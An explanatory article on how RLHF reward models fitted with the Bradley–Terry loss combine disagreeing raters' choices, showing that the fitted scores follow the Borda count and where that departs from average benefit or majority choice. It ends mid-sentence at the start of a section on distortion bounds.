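# What reward models aggregate when raters disagree

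## How a reward model is fitted to raters' choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that they cannot write down as a rule. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A program can check whether a sum is right, but it cannot settle which poem is better. Most people who read both can still say which they prefer. RLHF collects many such choices and condenses them into a score that training can then raise.

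A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. It is fitted to choices made by raters, who are often paid workers. Raters disagree, but the model usually receives their choices pooled, with no record of who chose or why, so one number has to represent conflicting judgments. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions, covers how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. It applies to reward models because Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under idealised conditions the usual fitting method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how well it does on average against the others.

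### From a pair of answers to a trained model

A developer starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good example answers. For each prompt in a large collection, the developer draws two or more answers. A rater reads them and marks the best one, following a guideline that explains what to judge and how. The guideline for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave raters pages of advice on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI published it in 2022, but Lambert notes that people outside a laboratory normally never see such instructions.

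Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer over another. Raters for early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to lean one way, while other interfaces offer five points and allow a tie. Almost all developers reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting, so a slight preference is recorded the same way as a strong one. Some raters rank several answers at once, and developers often split the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers yields six pairs.

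Once the reward model has learned to score answers from these pairs, the developer trains the language model towards high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

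Here $\pi$ is the language model under training, $x$ a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart the two models' probabilities are. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers' scores differ by 0.5, the odds shift towards the higher-scored one by a factor of about 1.6 when $\beta = 1$ and about 148 when $\beta = 10$. A small distortion in the scores can therefore cause a large distortion in the model's behaviour.

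Outsiders have rarely been able to look for such distortions. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that finished language models are tested heavily, but developers had seldom released the reward models used to train them.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Fix a prompt and write $r(a)$ for the score of answer $a$. The chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

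$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding ten to every score leaves these predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

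Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $a^+$ the chosen answer and $a^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(a^+)-r(a^-)\big) = \log\!\Big(1+e^{-(r(a^+)-r(a^-))}\Big).$$

Summed over the dataset, this is the logistic loss, and training adjusts the reward model to lower it.

Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the rater picks A and $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the rater picks B. Training changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss. A's score rises in proportion to 0.31 if the rater picks A, and falls in proportion to 0.69 if the rater makes the less expected choice, B. B's score moves by the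 same amount in the opposite direction. After a choice of A, a step of size 1 would change the scores to 1.51 and 0.09 and raise the prediction to about 0.81. In a real reward model, training adjusts weights that all answers share, so the scores of other answers change as well.

If 70 of 100 raters shown the same pair choose A, the upward and downward corrections cancel when the predicted chance of A is 0.70, which happens at a score gap of $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$. For a single pair, the fitted gap is therefore the vote share expressed as log-odds. A unanimous vote has no finite best-fitting gap, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution.

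### Disagreement as error

The usual reading is that the 30 raters who chose B made a mistake. On this reading, each answer has one true score, each rater perceives that score plus a random error, and each picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the result is the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model. In both models, the raters are interchangeable, and enough comparisons will average out their errors. Halpern and colleagues note that methods built on this reading have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

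Two different situations could produce the same 70 to 30 split. Every rater could be unsure and pick A seven times in ten, or 70 raters could always pick A and 30 always pick B because they want different things. The fitted reward gap is 0.85 in both cases, and anonymous choices on a single pair cannot distinguish them.

Adding a third answer can reveal the difference. Suppose 70 raters rank A over B over C, the other 30 rank C over B over A, and all of them always choose according to their rankings. A then beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 70 to 30. But odds multiply along a chain under the Bradley–Terry model, so odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, or a share of about 84%. No set of three scores can reproduce all three 70% shares. If raters compare each pair equally often, the fit with the lowest loss puts A at about 0.58, B at 0 and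 C at −0.58. These scores predict shares of 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. More data would not help, because the mismatch comes from the raters' disagreement and not from errors.

Lambert objects to the assumption of a single score for a different reason. The formal justification for putting a number on preferences is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy certain axioms, including that the person can compare any two options and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert argues that raters satisfy essentially none of the axioms, since their preferences drift while they work, depend on how someone frames the question and can be circular. This objection concerns individual raters, whereas in the three-answer example each of the 100 raters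 is consistent and the misfit appears only when a developer pools their choices.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the causes of such splits "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. A company may record which rater made which choice, but if the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, the rater's identity is still hidden context.

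Formally, they replace the single true score of an answer with a utility $u(a,z)$ that depends on the answer $a$ and on an unrecorded $z$, which varies from one comparison to the next according to some distribution $\mathcal{D}_z$. Given $z$, the outcome of a comparison is fixed:

$$O(a,b,z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u(a,z)>u(b,z)\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } u(a,z)=u(b,z)\\ 0 & \text{if } u(a,z)<u(b,z).\end{cases}$$

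The reward model never receives $z$, so the most that even unlimited data can give it is the average,

$$p(a,b)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_z}\big[O(a,b,z)\big].$$

This is the pairwise preference probability. When $z$ stands for the rater, it is the share of the rater population that prefers $a$ to $b$.

Their running example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' choices. The variable $z$ is family income, and 80% of the customers come from high-income families. These customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the other 20% prefer answers that mention it. Then $p(\text{leave out},\text{mention}) = 0.8$, and a Bradley–Terry fit to this one pair scores the answer without the grant $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher. Because $O$ records the direction of each preference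 but not its strength, the gap would be 1.39 whether the low-income students were mildly curious about the grant or could not afford college without it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace hidden context to four sources. One is information that the rater has and the model lacks. Choices might shift with the day of the week or the month, but the model's input includes no dates. Another is a mixture of objectives. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, raters judged about half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the rest by which was more harmless. An answer that clearly explains a dangerous procedure may win under one criterion and lose under the other, and a reward model trained on the combined data gets no information about which criterion applied. A mixture can also arise unplanned, when raters interpret one guideline in two ways.

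Raters may also understand the task in the same way but want different things, in which case $z$ is the identity of the rater. The remaining source of disagreement is irrational or careless choice. To model it, let $z$ be a list of independent normal errors, one for each answer, and let $u(a,z)=\mu(a)+z(a)$, where $\mu(a)$ is the rater's settled opinion of the answer. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model again, so treating disagreement as error is a special case of hidden context in which $z$ has nothing to do with what anybody wants.

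Because any disagreement fits this definition, a developer learns very little from being told that a dataset contains hidden context. The developer needs to know what $z$ consists of, how it is distributed, and whether it affects some answers more than others.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Laboratories now use other methods alongside reward models trained on human comparisons to shape a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that the vast majority of alignment training for the Claude 4 models used standard RLHF data from chat. Anthropic has since added documents about Claude's constitution (its written statement of the values it wants the model to have), example answers that reason from those values, and a wider range of training situations. It still uses human comparisons, and its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the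 tasks of its paid workers. The October 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub also lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

In a July summary of its training content, Google (2026) lists human-preference data, instruction-tuning data and reinforcement learning data as part of the later stage of training for Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the same three. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers synthetic data, users' interactions with its products and material that vendors and professionals created, but has no separate entry for human comparisons. This omission is weak evidence about whether OpenAI used such comparisons, because the form covers where data came from, not how the company used them. None of these documents gives proportions, so the public does not know how much of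 a current model's behaviour comes from raters' choices.

The rater can also be an AI model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) contains a prompt that gives a model the full text of Claude's constitution and several candidate answers, then asks it to explain in two or three sentences which answer is best by those principles and to name it. A developer could fit Bradley–Terry scores to these choices in the usual way. A written specification does not remove the need to aggregate. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself the product of weighing principles against one another, and that someone must still use discretion where the principles conflict. If a model judges by honesty in one comparison and by kindness in the next, the principle it used is also hidden context.

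Whether the choices come from paid workers, users or another model, the fitting step returns one score $r(a)$ for each answer. The utility $u(a,z)$ behind the choices, however, may differ for every value of $z$. If $z$ is only random error around a true score, $r(a)$ estimates that score. If $z$ is a person's income, a reading of the guideline or a criterion that the dataset does not record, there may be no true score to estimate. The fit still produces a score, and training still pushes the language model towards answers that score highly, but it is unclear what the score represents.

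## Why the fitted score ranks answers by Borda count

Under idealised conditions, a fitted score ranks answers by their Borda counts, even if it doesn't estimate any true quality. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count for elections in the late eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none.

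Borda objected to electing whoever has the most first places, and used an example with 21 voters. Eight rank A over B over C, seven rank B over C over A, and six rank C over B over A. A has the most first places, yet 13 of the 21 voters rank both B and C above A. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, B wins with 28 points, C has 19 and A has 16.

Raters usually compare pairs rather than rank a whole list, but head-to-head votes yield the same points as full rankings. A voter who puts B second of three prefers B to one rival, so B earns one point. B's 28 points are the 13 votes for B against A plus the 15 for B against C. Dividing by the number of voters and the number of rivals turns points into an average win rate. For a model's answer, the Borda count is this win rate, the average chance that a rater prefers the answer to one drawn from the set that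 raters compared it with.

### The theorem and its conditions

Fix a prompt and a finite set of candidate answers. Each comparison pairs two independent draws from the set, and $q(b)$ is the chance that a draw produces answer $b$. As before, $p(a,b)$ is the pairwise preference probability. An answer paired with itself counts as a tie, so $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$. The Borda count of $a$ is

$$B(a)=\sum_b q(b)\,p(a,b).$$

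Let $r^*$ be a set of finite scores that makes the average Bradley–Terry loss as small as possible. Then, for any two answers that the draws can produce,

$$r^*(a)>r^*(b)\iff B(a)>B(b).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for the case where every pair is equally likely. Halpern and colleagues gave a shorter proof that holds for general $q$.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that the recorded shares equal the population's. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a paper about leaderboards that rank AI models by votes, proves a version for finite data. If every pair receives the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank the candidates exactly as their recorded wins do. The scores therefore still follow a Borda count when there are few votes, but the Borda count of the recorded votes may differ from the population's.

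The theorem also assumes that each answer's score can change without affecting any other answer's score, which is not true of a real reward model, and that the two answers in a pair come from the same known distribution. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* warns that the result may fail if some pairs receive more votes than others. Real pipelines depart from all of these conditions to some degree, which can change the aggregation rule.

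Finally, the best scores have to be finite. A unanimous vote on one pair always prevents this when there are only two answers, but not always when there are more. If all raters preferred $b$ to $c$, but some preferred $c$ to $a$ and others $a$ to $b$, the scores would stay finite. They diverge only if the answers can be split into two groups such that no rater prefers an answer in the second group to one in the first. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a graph-theoretic procedure for analysing such data. Adding a small penalty on large scores keeps them finite in every case.

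### The proof

For one prompt, the average loss is

$$L(r)=-\sum_{a,b} q(a)\,q(b)\,p(a,b)\,\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

Each term is the loss on a comparison that $a$ wins against $b$, weighted by how often that happens. The function is convex because $\log(1+e^{-t})$ has the positive second derivative $e^t/(1+e^t)^2$. Any scores at which all the slopes are zero therefore minimize it.

To find the slope for $r(a)$, take a single rival $b$ and write $d=r(a)-r(b)$. The pair contributes one term for the raters who choose $a$ and another for those who choose $b$. Since the slope of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, raising $r(a)$ changes the first term at the rate $-p(a,b)\,(1-\sigma(d))$ and the second at the rate $(1-p(a,b))\,\sigma(d)$. These add up to $\sigma(d)-p(a,b)$, which is the predicted share for $a$ minus the actual share. Over all rivals,

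$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)}=q(a)\sum_b q(b)\Big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)-p(a,b)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every $a$, which gives

$$\sum_b q(b)\,\sigma\big(r^*(a)-r^*(b)\big)=B(a).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the average win rate that raters gave it. The fit makes the two equal. With only two answers, the model must therefore reproduce the vote on that pair, so a 70 to 30 split gives a score gap of about 0.85. With more answers, only each answer's average has to match, so the model can be wrong about every pair as long as the errors cancel for each answer.

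The remaining step turns matching averages into matching orders. Define

$$f(t)=\sum_b q(b)\,\sigma\big(t-r^*(b)\big),$$

the average win rate of an answer with score $t$ against the whole set. The balance equation now reads $B(a)=f(r^*(a))$, and it holds with the same function $f$ for every answer. Each term in $f$ rises strictly with $t$, so $f$ does too. A higher score therefore means a higher Borda count, and a higher Borda count a higher score.

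The proof uses a single $f$ because all answers face the same opponents. If raters compared $a$ mostly with weak answers and $b$ mostly with strong ones, each answer would have its own $f$, and a higher win rate would no longer imply a higher score.

The match between the fitted scores and Borda count also requires the predicted win rate to rise strictly with the score gap. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic curve with one that never falls but can have flat stretches. Two answers with different scores can then have the same predicted win rate against every opponent. For that model, the paper recommends ranking by Borda count instead of by the scores.

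The logistic formula also makes the slope for each pair equal to the difference between prediction and vote. The normal curve in the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead multiplies each difference by a weight that depends on the predicted share. The fit then balances weighted averages, so the scores are no longer guaranteed to follow the Borda order.

The fitted score still ranks answers by Borda count with a penalty on large scores, if all answers are equally likely to come up. The penalty adds a multiple of $r^*(a)$ to the balance equation, and the sum still increases strictly with the score.

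### Three answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a small example in one of their proofs. Of the raters, 60% rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$, 30% rank $b$ over $c$ over $a$, and 10% rank $c$ over $b$ over $a$. It follows that 60% prefer $a$ to $b$, 60% prefer $a$ to $c$, and 90% prefer $b$ to $c$. If every answer is equally likely to come up, the Borda counts are

$$B(a)=\tfrac13(0.5+0.6+0.6)\approx0.57,\quad B(b)=\tfrac13(0.4+0.5+0.9)=0.60,\quad B(c)=\tfrac13(0.4+0.1+0.5)\approx0.33.$$

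The 0.5 in each sum comes from comparing the answer with itself. It is the same for all three, so it does not affect their order. Answer $b$ comes first, although $a$ beats each of the others in a majority vote.

The theorem says that the fitted scores must put $b$ first too. Without a penalty, and with the score of $c$ set to 0, the balance equations are

$$\sigma(r_a-r_b)+\sigma(r_a)=1.2,\qquad \sigma(r_b-r_a)+\sigma(r_b)=1.3.$$

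Their solution is $r_a\approx1.03$ and $r_b\approx1.17$. These scores imply the following predictions.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ against $b$ | 60% | 46% |
| $a$ against $c$ | 60% | 74% |
| $b$ against $c$ | 90% | 76% |

The model predicts that about 54% of raters prefer $b$ to $a$, but 60% actually prefer $a$. All three predictions are off by the same 13.6 percentage points because the model has to get each answer's average right. It underestimates $a$ against $b$ by 13.6 points, so it has to overestimate $a$ against $c$ by the same amount.

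More data would not move $a$ back to the top. The fit already overestimates $a$ against $c$ and underestimates $b$ against $c$, so raising $a$ or lowering $b$ would make one of those predictions worse. The lowest-loss scores that reproduce the 60% vote for $a$ over $b$ are about 1.31 for $a$ and 0.91 for $b$, and they give a total loss over the three pairs of 1.87 instead of 1.81. Without $c$, the fit would put $a$ above $b$ by $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$.

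With $\beta=10$, training the language model on these scores would raise the odds of producing $b$ instead of $a$ by a factor of about 4.3. That is a poor outcome for the 60% who preferred $a$, particularly if their preference was strong.

Borda's 21 voters held these same three rankings in different proportions. In his example, 38% of the voters put A first and a majority preferred each rival to A, so B's victory corrected an evident fault. Here a clear majority puts $a$ first, and the same rule still chooses $b$. Someone with only the scores cannot tell which situation produced them. The scores and the comparison set are enough to recover the Borda counts but not the head-to-head votes. For example, the average predicted win rate of $b$ is $(0.5+0.536+0.764)/3=0.60$, which gives its Borda count.

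### Percentiles in place of utilities

The Borda count can also be written as an average over raters, which makes it easier to see what it leaves out. For a given hidden context $z$, such as one particular rater, let $F_z(x)$ be the fraction of the answers whose utility is below $x$, with ties counted as one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with every answer equally likely to come up,

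$$B(a)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big].$$

The proof swaps the order of two averages. The Borda count of $a$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to an opponent, averaged over opponents. For a single rater, averaging over opponents gives the fraction of answers the rater ranks below $a$, which is the percentile of $a$ in that rater's ranking. The Borda count is therefore the mean of these percentiles across raters.

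In the three-answer example a rater's top answer has percentile $(0.5+1+1)/3\approx0.83$, the middle one 0.50 and the bottom one 0.17.

| Raters | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Weighted average | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

In the example, the 60% assign a utility of 10 to $a$, 3 to $b$ and 2 to $c$. Answer $a$ leads $b$ by seven units and $b$ leads $c$ by one, but each lead counts as one step of one third. The table would be the same if $a$ were worth 1,000 to these raters, or 3.1, whereas expected utility, the average of the utilities, would change in both cases.

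Every rater's percentiles average one half over the set, so raters with weak preferences influence the scores as much as raters with strong ones. But a rater who judges twice as many pairs has twice the influence, because the average over $z$ is taken over comparisons, not raters.

If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, the percentile function is S-shaped, so differences near the middle of the range count for a lot and those at the extremes hardly count. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that this can hurt people with a strong and legitimate need, but can also protect everyone else from a few people with extreme wishes.

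They checked the theory with simulated data. Each answer $a$ is a number from 0 to 1, and $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. An answer below 0.8 has utility $a$. An answer of 0.8 or more has utility $2a$ if $z=1$ and zero if $z=0$. The expected utility of every answer is therefore $a$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Borda count, calculated from its definition, is $a+0.1$ below 0.8 and $0.5a+0.05$ from 0.8 upwards, so it drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at $a=0.8$.

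The answer 0.9 has a utility of 1.8 half the time, which puts it at about the 90th percentile, and a utility of zero the other half, which puts it at the 10th. Its Borda count is therefore 0.5. The answer 0.6 has a Borda count of 0.7, although its expected utility is lower. Scores fitted in the ordinary way closely followed the Borda count, not the expected utility. This simulation used one number per answer, so it is weak evidence of how closely a large reward model with shared weights would follow the Borda count.

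### From elections and chess to reward models

According to *A Continuous Rating Method for Preferential Voting*, Nikolaus von Kues introduced the method of rating candidates by their average rank in 1433, more than three centuries before Borda. The other half of the theorem, fitting scores to pairwise results, came from sport. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed that a player's chance of winning a game is the player's strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with strength equal to $e^{r}$. Zermelo chose the strengths that make the recorded results most probable and, as *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts, applied the method to the 1924 New York chess tournament.

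Zermelo also showed that the probability of the results has a single maximum and gave a way to compute it. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) reproduces the procedure. Let $W_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $s_i$ the strength of $i$. Start with any positive strengths and repeat

$$s_i\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j W_{ij}}{\sum_j (W_{ij}+W_{ji})/(s_i+s_j)},$$

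rescaling the strengths after each round. When they stop changing, multiplying out the fraction shows that each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. This is the balance equation from the proof.

In the three-answer example, if all strengths start equal, the first round makes each strength proportional to the answer's total wins, so the answers are already in Borda order. The scores are then 0.88 for $a$, 0.96 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The second round gives 1.02 for $a$ and 1.14 for $b$, and further rounds converge to 1.03 and 1.17.

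R. Duncan Luce's 1959 model extends Zermelo's from pairs to full rankings. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) shows that choosing strengths so that the model's average ranks equal the voters' average ranks gives the same equations as Zermelo's method. An option's average rank is the number of options minus the sum of its pairwise shares. In the example, $a$ has an average rank of 1.8, $b$ of 1.7 and $c$ of 2.5, and subtracting each from 3 gives the 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5 that appear in the fit.

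Halpern and colleagues describe the later history as long and fragmented. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the balance equation in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work, and so did Lester Ford in 1957. Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that the pairwise probabilities come from a Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption, the connection to voting matters little because ranking by true score, majority vote or Borda count gives the same order.

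Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the result in the form closest to the modern theorem. The connection between Borda count and Bradley–Terry fitting matters when the Bradley–Terry model is false. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal found that, as data accumulate, both methods converge to an optimal ranking under a weaker condition than the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model is true.

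Most of the mathematics was in place by 2023, and Siththaranjan and colleagues cite Rajkumar and Agarwal for similar results. They added a model in which the pairwise probabilities arise from hidden context. Earlier work had taken these probabilities as given or treated them as a noisy record of a true order. With hidden context, the Borda count describes how the fitted score combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as how it combines judgments from different people.

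Siththaranjan and colleagues also examine which voting rules can be computed from pairwise data. Suppose one rater ranks $b$ over $a$ over $c$ and another ranks $c$ over $a$ over $b$. Every pair is tied, as it would be if the rankings were $a$ over $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $b$ over $a$. A rule that gives three points for first place and one for second would put $a$ last in the first case and $b$ last in the second, so it can't be computed from the pairwise shares. They prove that, among rules that award points by rank, only Borda count and rescaled versions of it avoid this problem. Some rules of other kinds, including ones based on majority votes, can also be computed from the shares.

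Social choice results about the Borda count also apply to the fit, including the result that voters can gain by misreporting. In the three-answer example, suppose that 12 of every 100 raters, all from the group that ranks $a$ first, falsely report that they prefer $c$ to $b$ but report their preferences about $a$ truthfully. The share who prefer $b$ to $c$ drops from 90% to 78%. The sum of pairwise shares for $b$ falls from 1.30 to 1.18, below the 1.20 of $a$, so the fitted scores now put $a$ first.

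## When the Borda ranking departs from average benefit and majority choice

A developer might want the scores to follow expected utility (the average benefit to raters) or the majority's choice on each pair. If raters differ only by random error, the Borda order matches both, so the choice of rule matters little. If raters want different things, the Borda order can depart from either or both.

### Where the three orders agree

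The expected utility of answer $a$ is $\bar u(a)$, and hidden context adds a deviation $\epsilon(a)=u(a,z)-\bar u(a)$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by expected utility if the deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. The proof also requires a mild technical condition on small differences between deviations, which normal and uniform deviations satisfy.

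Suppose $\bar u(a)>\bar u(b)$. Against any third answer, $a$ and $b$ have the same spread of errors, but $a$ has a higher average, so it wins at least as often as $b$. In a direct comparison, the errors are equally likely to favour either answer, so the higher average gives $a$ more than half of the votes. The answer with the higher average therefore has the higher Borda count, and a majority prefers it, so the Borda, average-benefit and majority orders are the same. For example, if three answers have average values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the answers win about 70%, 50% and 30% of their comparisons with the other two.

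These conditions are plausible when raters check which of several programs sorts a list correctly and occasionally make mistakes. They are much less plausible for a request for a political joke, where some candidate jokes divide raters and others do not, so the deviations have different distributions. Independence also fails if a rater dislikes long answers, because that rater rates all of them lower. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset that violates them may still produce the right order.

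### The best answer in second place

In the three-answer example, the fit gives $b$ the top score, although 60% of raters prefer $a$ to each of the other answers. The example's utilities come from Siththaranjan and colleagues.

| Raters | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The fit can miss the answer with the highest average benefit even when the majority prefers it. Here the majority prefers the answer with the higher average in all three pairs, but the fit still ranks $b$ first. A language model that always answered $b$ would deliver an average benefit of 2.8 instead of 6.

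Borda count adds up the steps in each rater's ranking and ignores how much utility each step is worth. The 60% place $a$ one step above $b$, which gives $a$ 60 steps per 100 raters. The 30% place $b$ two steps above $a$, because $c$ lies in between, and the 10% place $b$ one step above $a$, which gives $b$ 70 steps. But the single step is worth seven units of utility to each rater in the 60%, while the two steps together are worth only three to each rater in the 30%.

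*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) describes this failure in terms of voting theory. Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, which means that if every rater prefers one answer to another, it ranks that answer higher. But it violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the order given by pairwise majority votes whenever those votes form a consistent ranking. An answer that wins every head-to-head vote still can't come last, because its Borda count is above one half and the counts average one half over the comparison set. By the same reasoning, an answer that loses every head-to-head vote can't come first.

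*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that reward learning respects majorities if a single rater labels each pair. This is consistent with the example, because the majority on each pair is then one person's choice, which may differ from the population's. If a separate, randomly chosen rater judges each pair in the three-answer example, answer $a$ wins both of its comparisons with probability $0.6\times0.6=36\%$, and $b$ wins both of its comparisons with probability $0.4\times0.9=36\%$. Following the recorded majority would then favour $b$ as often as $a$.

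### A large need against a mild dislike

With only two answers, Borda count is the same as a majority vote, which can also rank the answer with the lower average utility first. In the college-aid example, the 80% of students who have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant outvote the 20% who have low incomes and want to. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers each high-income student's utility by one unit and raises each low-income student's by 20. Mentioning it then raises average utility by $0.2\times20-0.8\times1=3.2$. The average rises whenever a low-income student gains more than four times what a high-income student loses, but the fitted reward model still ranks the answer that omits the grant higher.

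The developer could ask for ratings instead of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical utilities by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error, converges to expected utility whatever the hidden context. Such a model would rank the answer with the grant first. This approach assumes that raters can report utilities on a common scale, so that an 8 from one student means as much as an 8 from another.

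### Why comparisons cannot reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of expected utilities from comparisons with hidden context, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss cannot guarantee that order. Their proof uses only two answers and two hypothetical populations.

Suppose two populations of raters compare answers $a$ and $b$, and $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, $b$ is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, $b$ is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Half of the raters choose $b$ in both populations, so the two datasets are statistically identical however many comparisons the developer collects. A deterministic method must return the same ranking for both populations, and that ranking is wrong about average benefit in at least one of them.

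The proof assumes that raters always choose the answer they prefer. If their choices are partly random, a rater with a weak preference will sometimes pick the other answer, so repeated judgments of the same pair by one rater would show how strongly that rater felt. Anonymous choices from many raters mix these signals together. Halpern and colleagues point out that average utility then can't be recovered unless the probability of choosing an answer increases linearly with its utility advantage over the other.

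Populations with the same choice rates can differ in average benefit because the logistic curve is not a straight line. Suppose each rater chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model. A quarter of them value $b$ four units more than $a$ and choose it 98% of the time. The other three quarters value $b$ 0.67 units less than $a$ and choose it 34% of the time. The first group's preference is six times as strong as the second's, but it moves the choice rate only three times as far from 50%. Overall, half of the choices go to $b$, just as they would if everyone were indifferent, yet $b$ is better by half a unit on average. Reversing every preference gives a population with the same split in which $b$ is worse by half a unit on average.

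### How large the loss can be

A rule that can't always find the best answer might still reliably find a good one. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best answer, and a distortion of 3 would mean that it can deliver as little as a third of the best average utility.

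Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of several alignment methods. They assume that each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(a)-u(b))\big)$. The number $\eta$, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow utilities. At $\eta=0$ raters choose at random, and as $\eta$ grows they almost always choose the answer they prefer. If a rater picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, then $\eta=\ln 99\approx4.6$. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for this number, which is a different quantity from the $\beta$ that sets the strength of training.)

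Their bounds use the quantity

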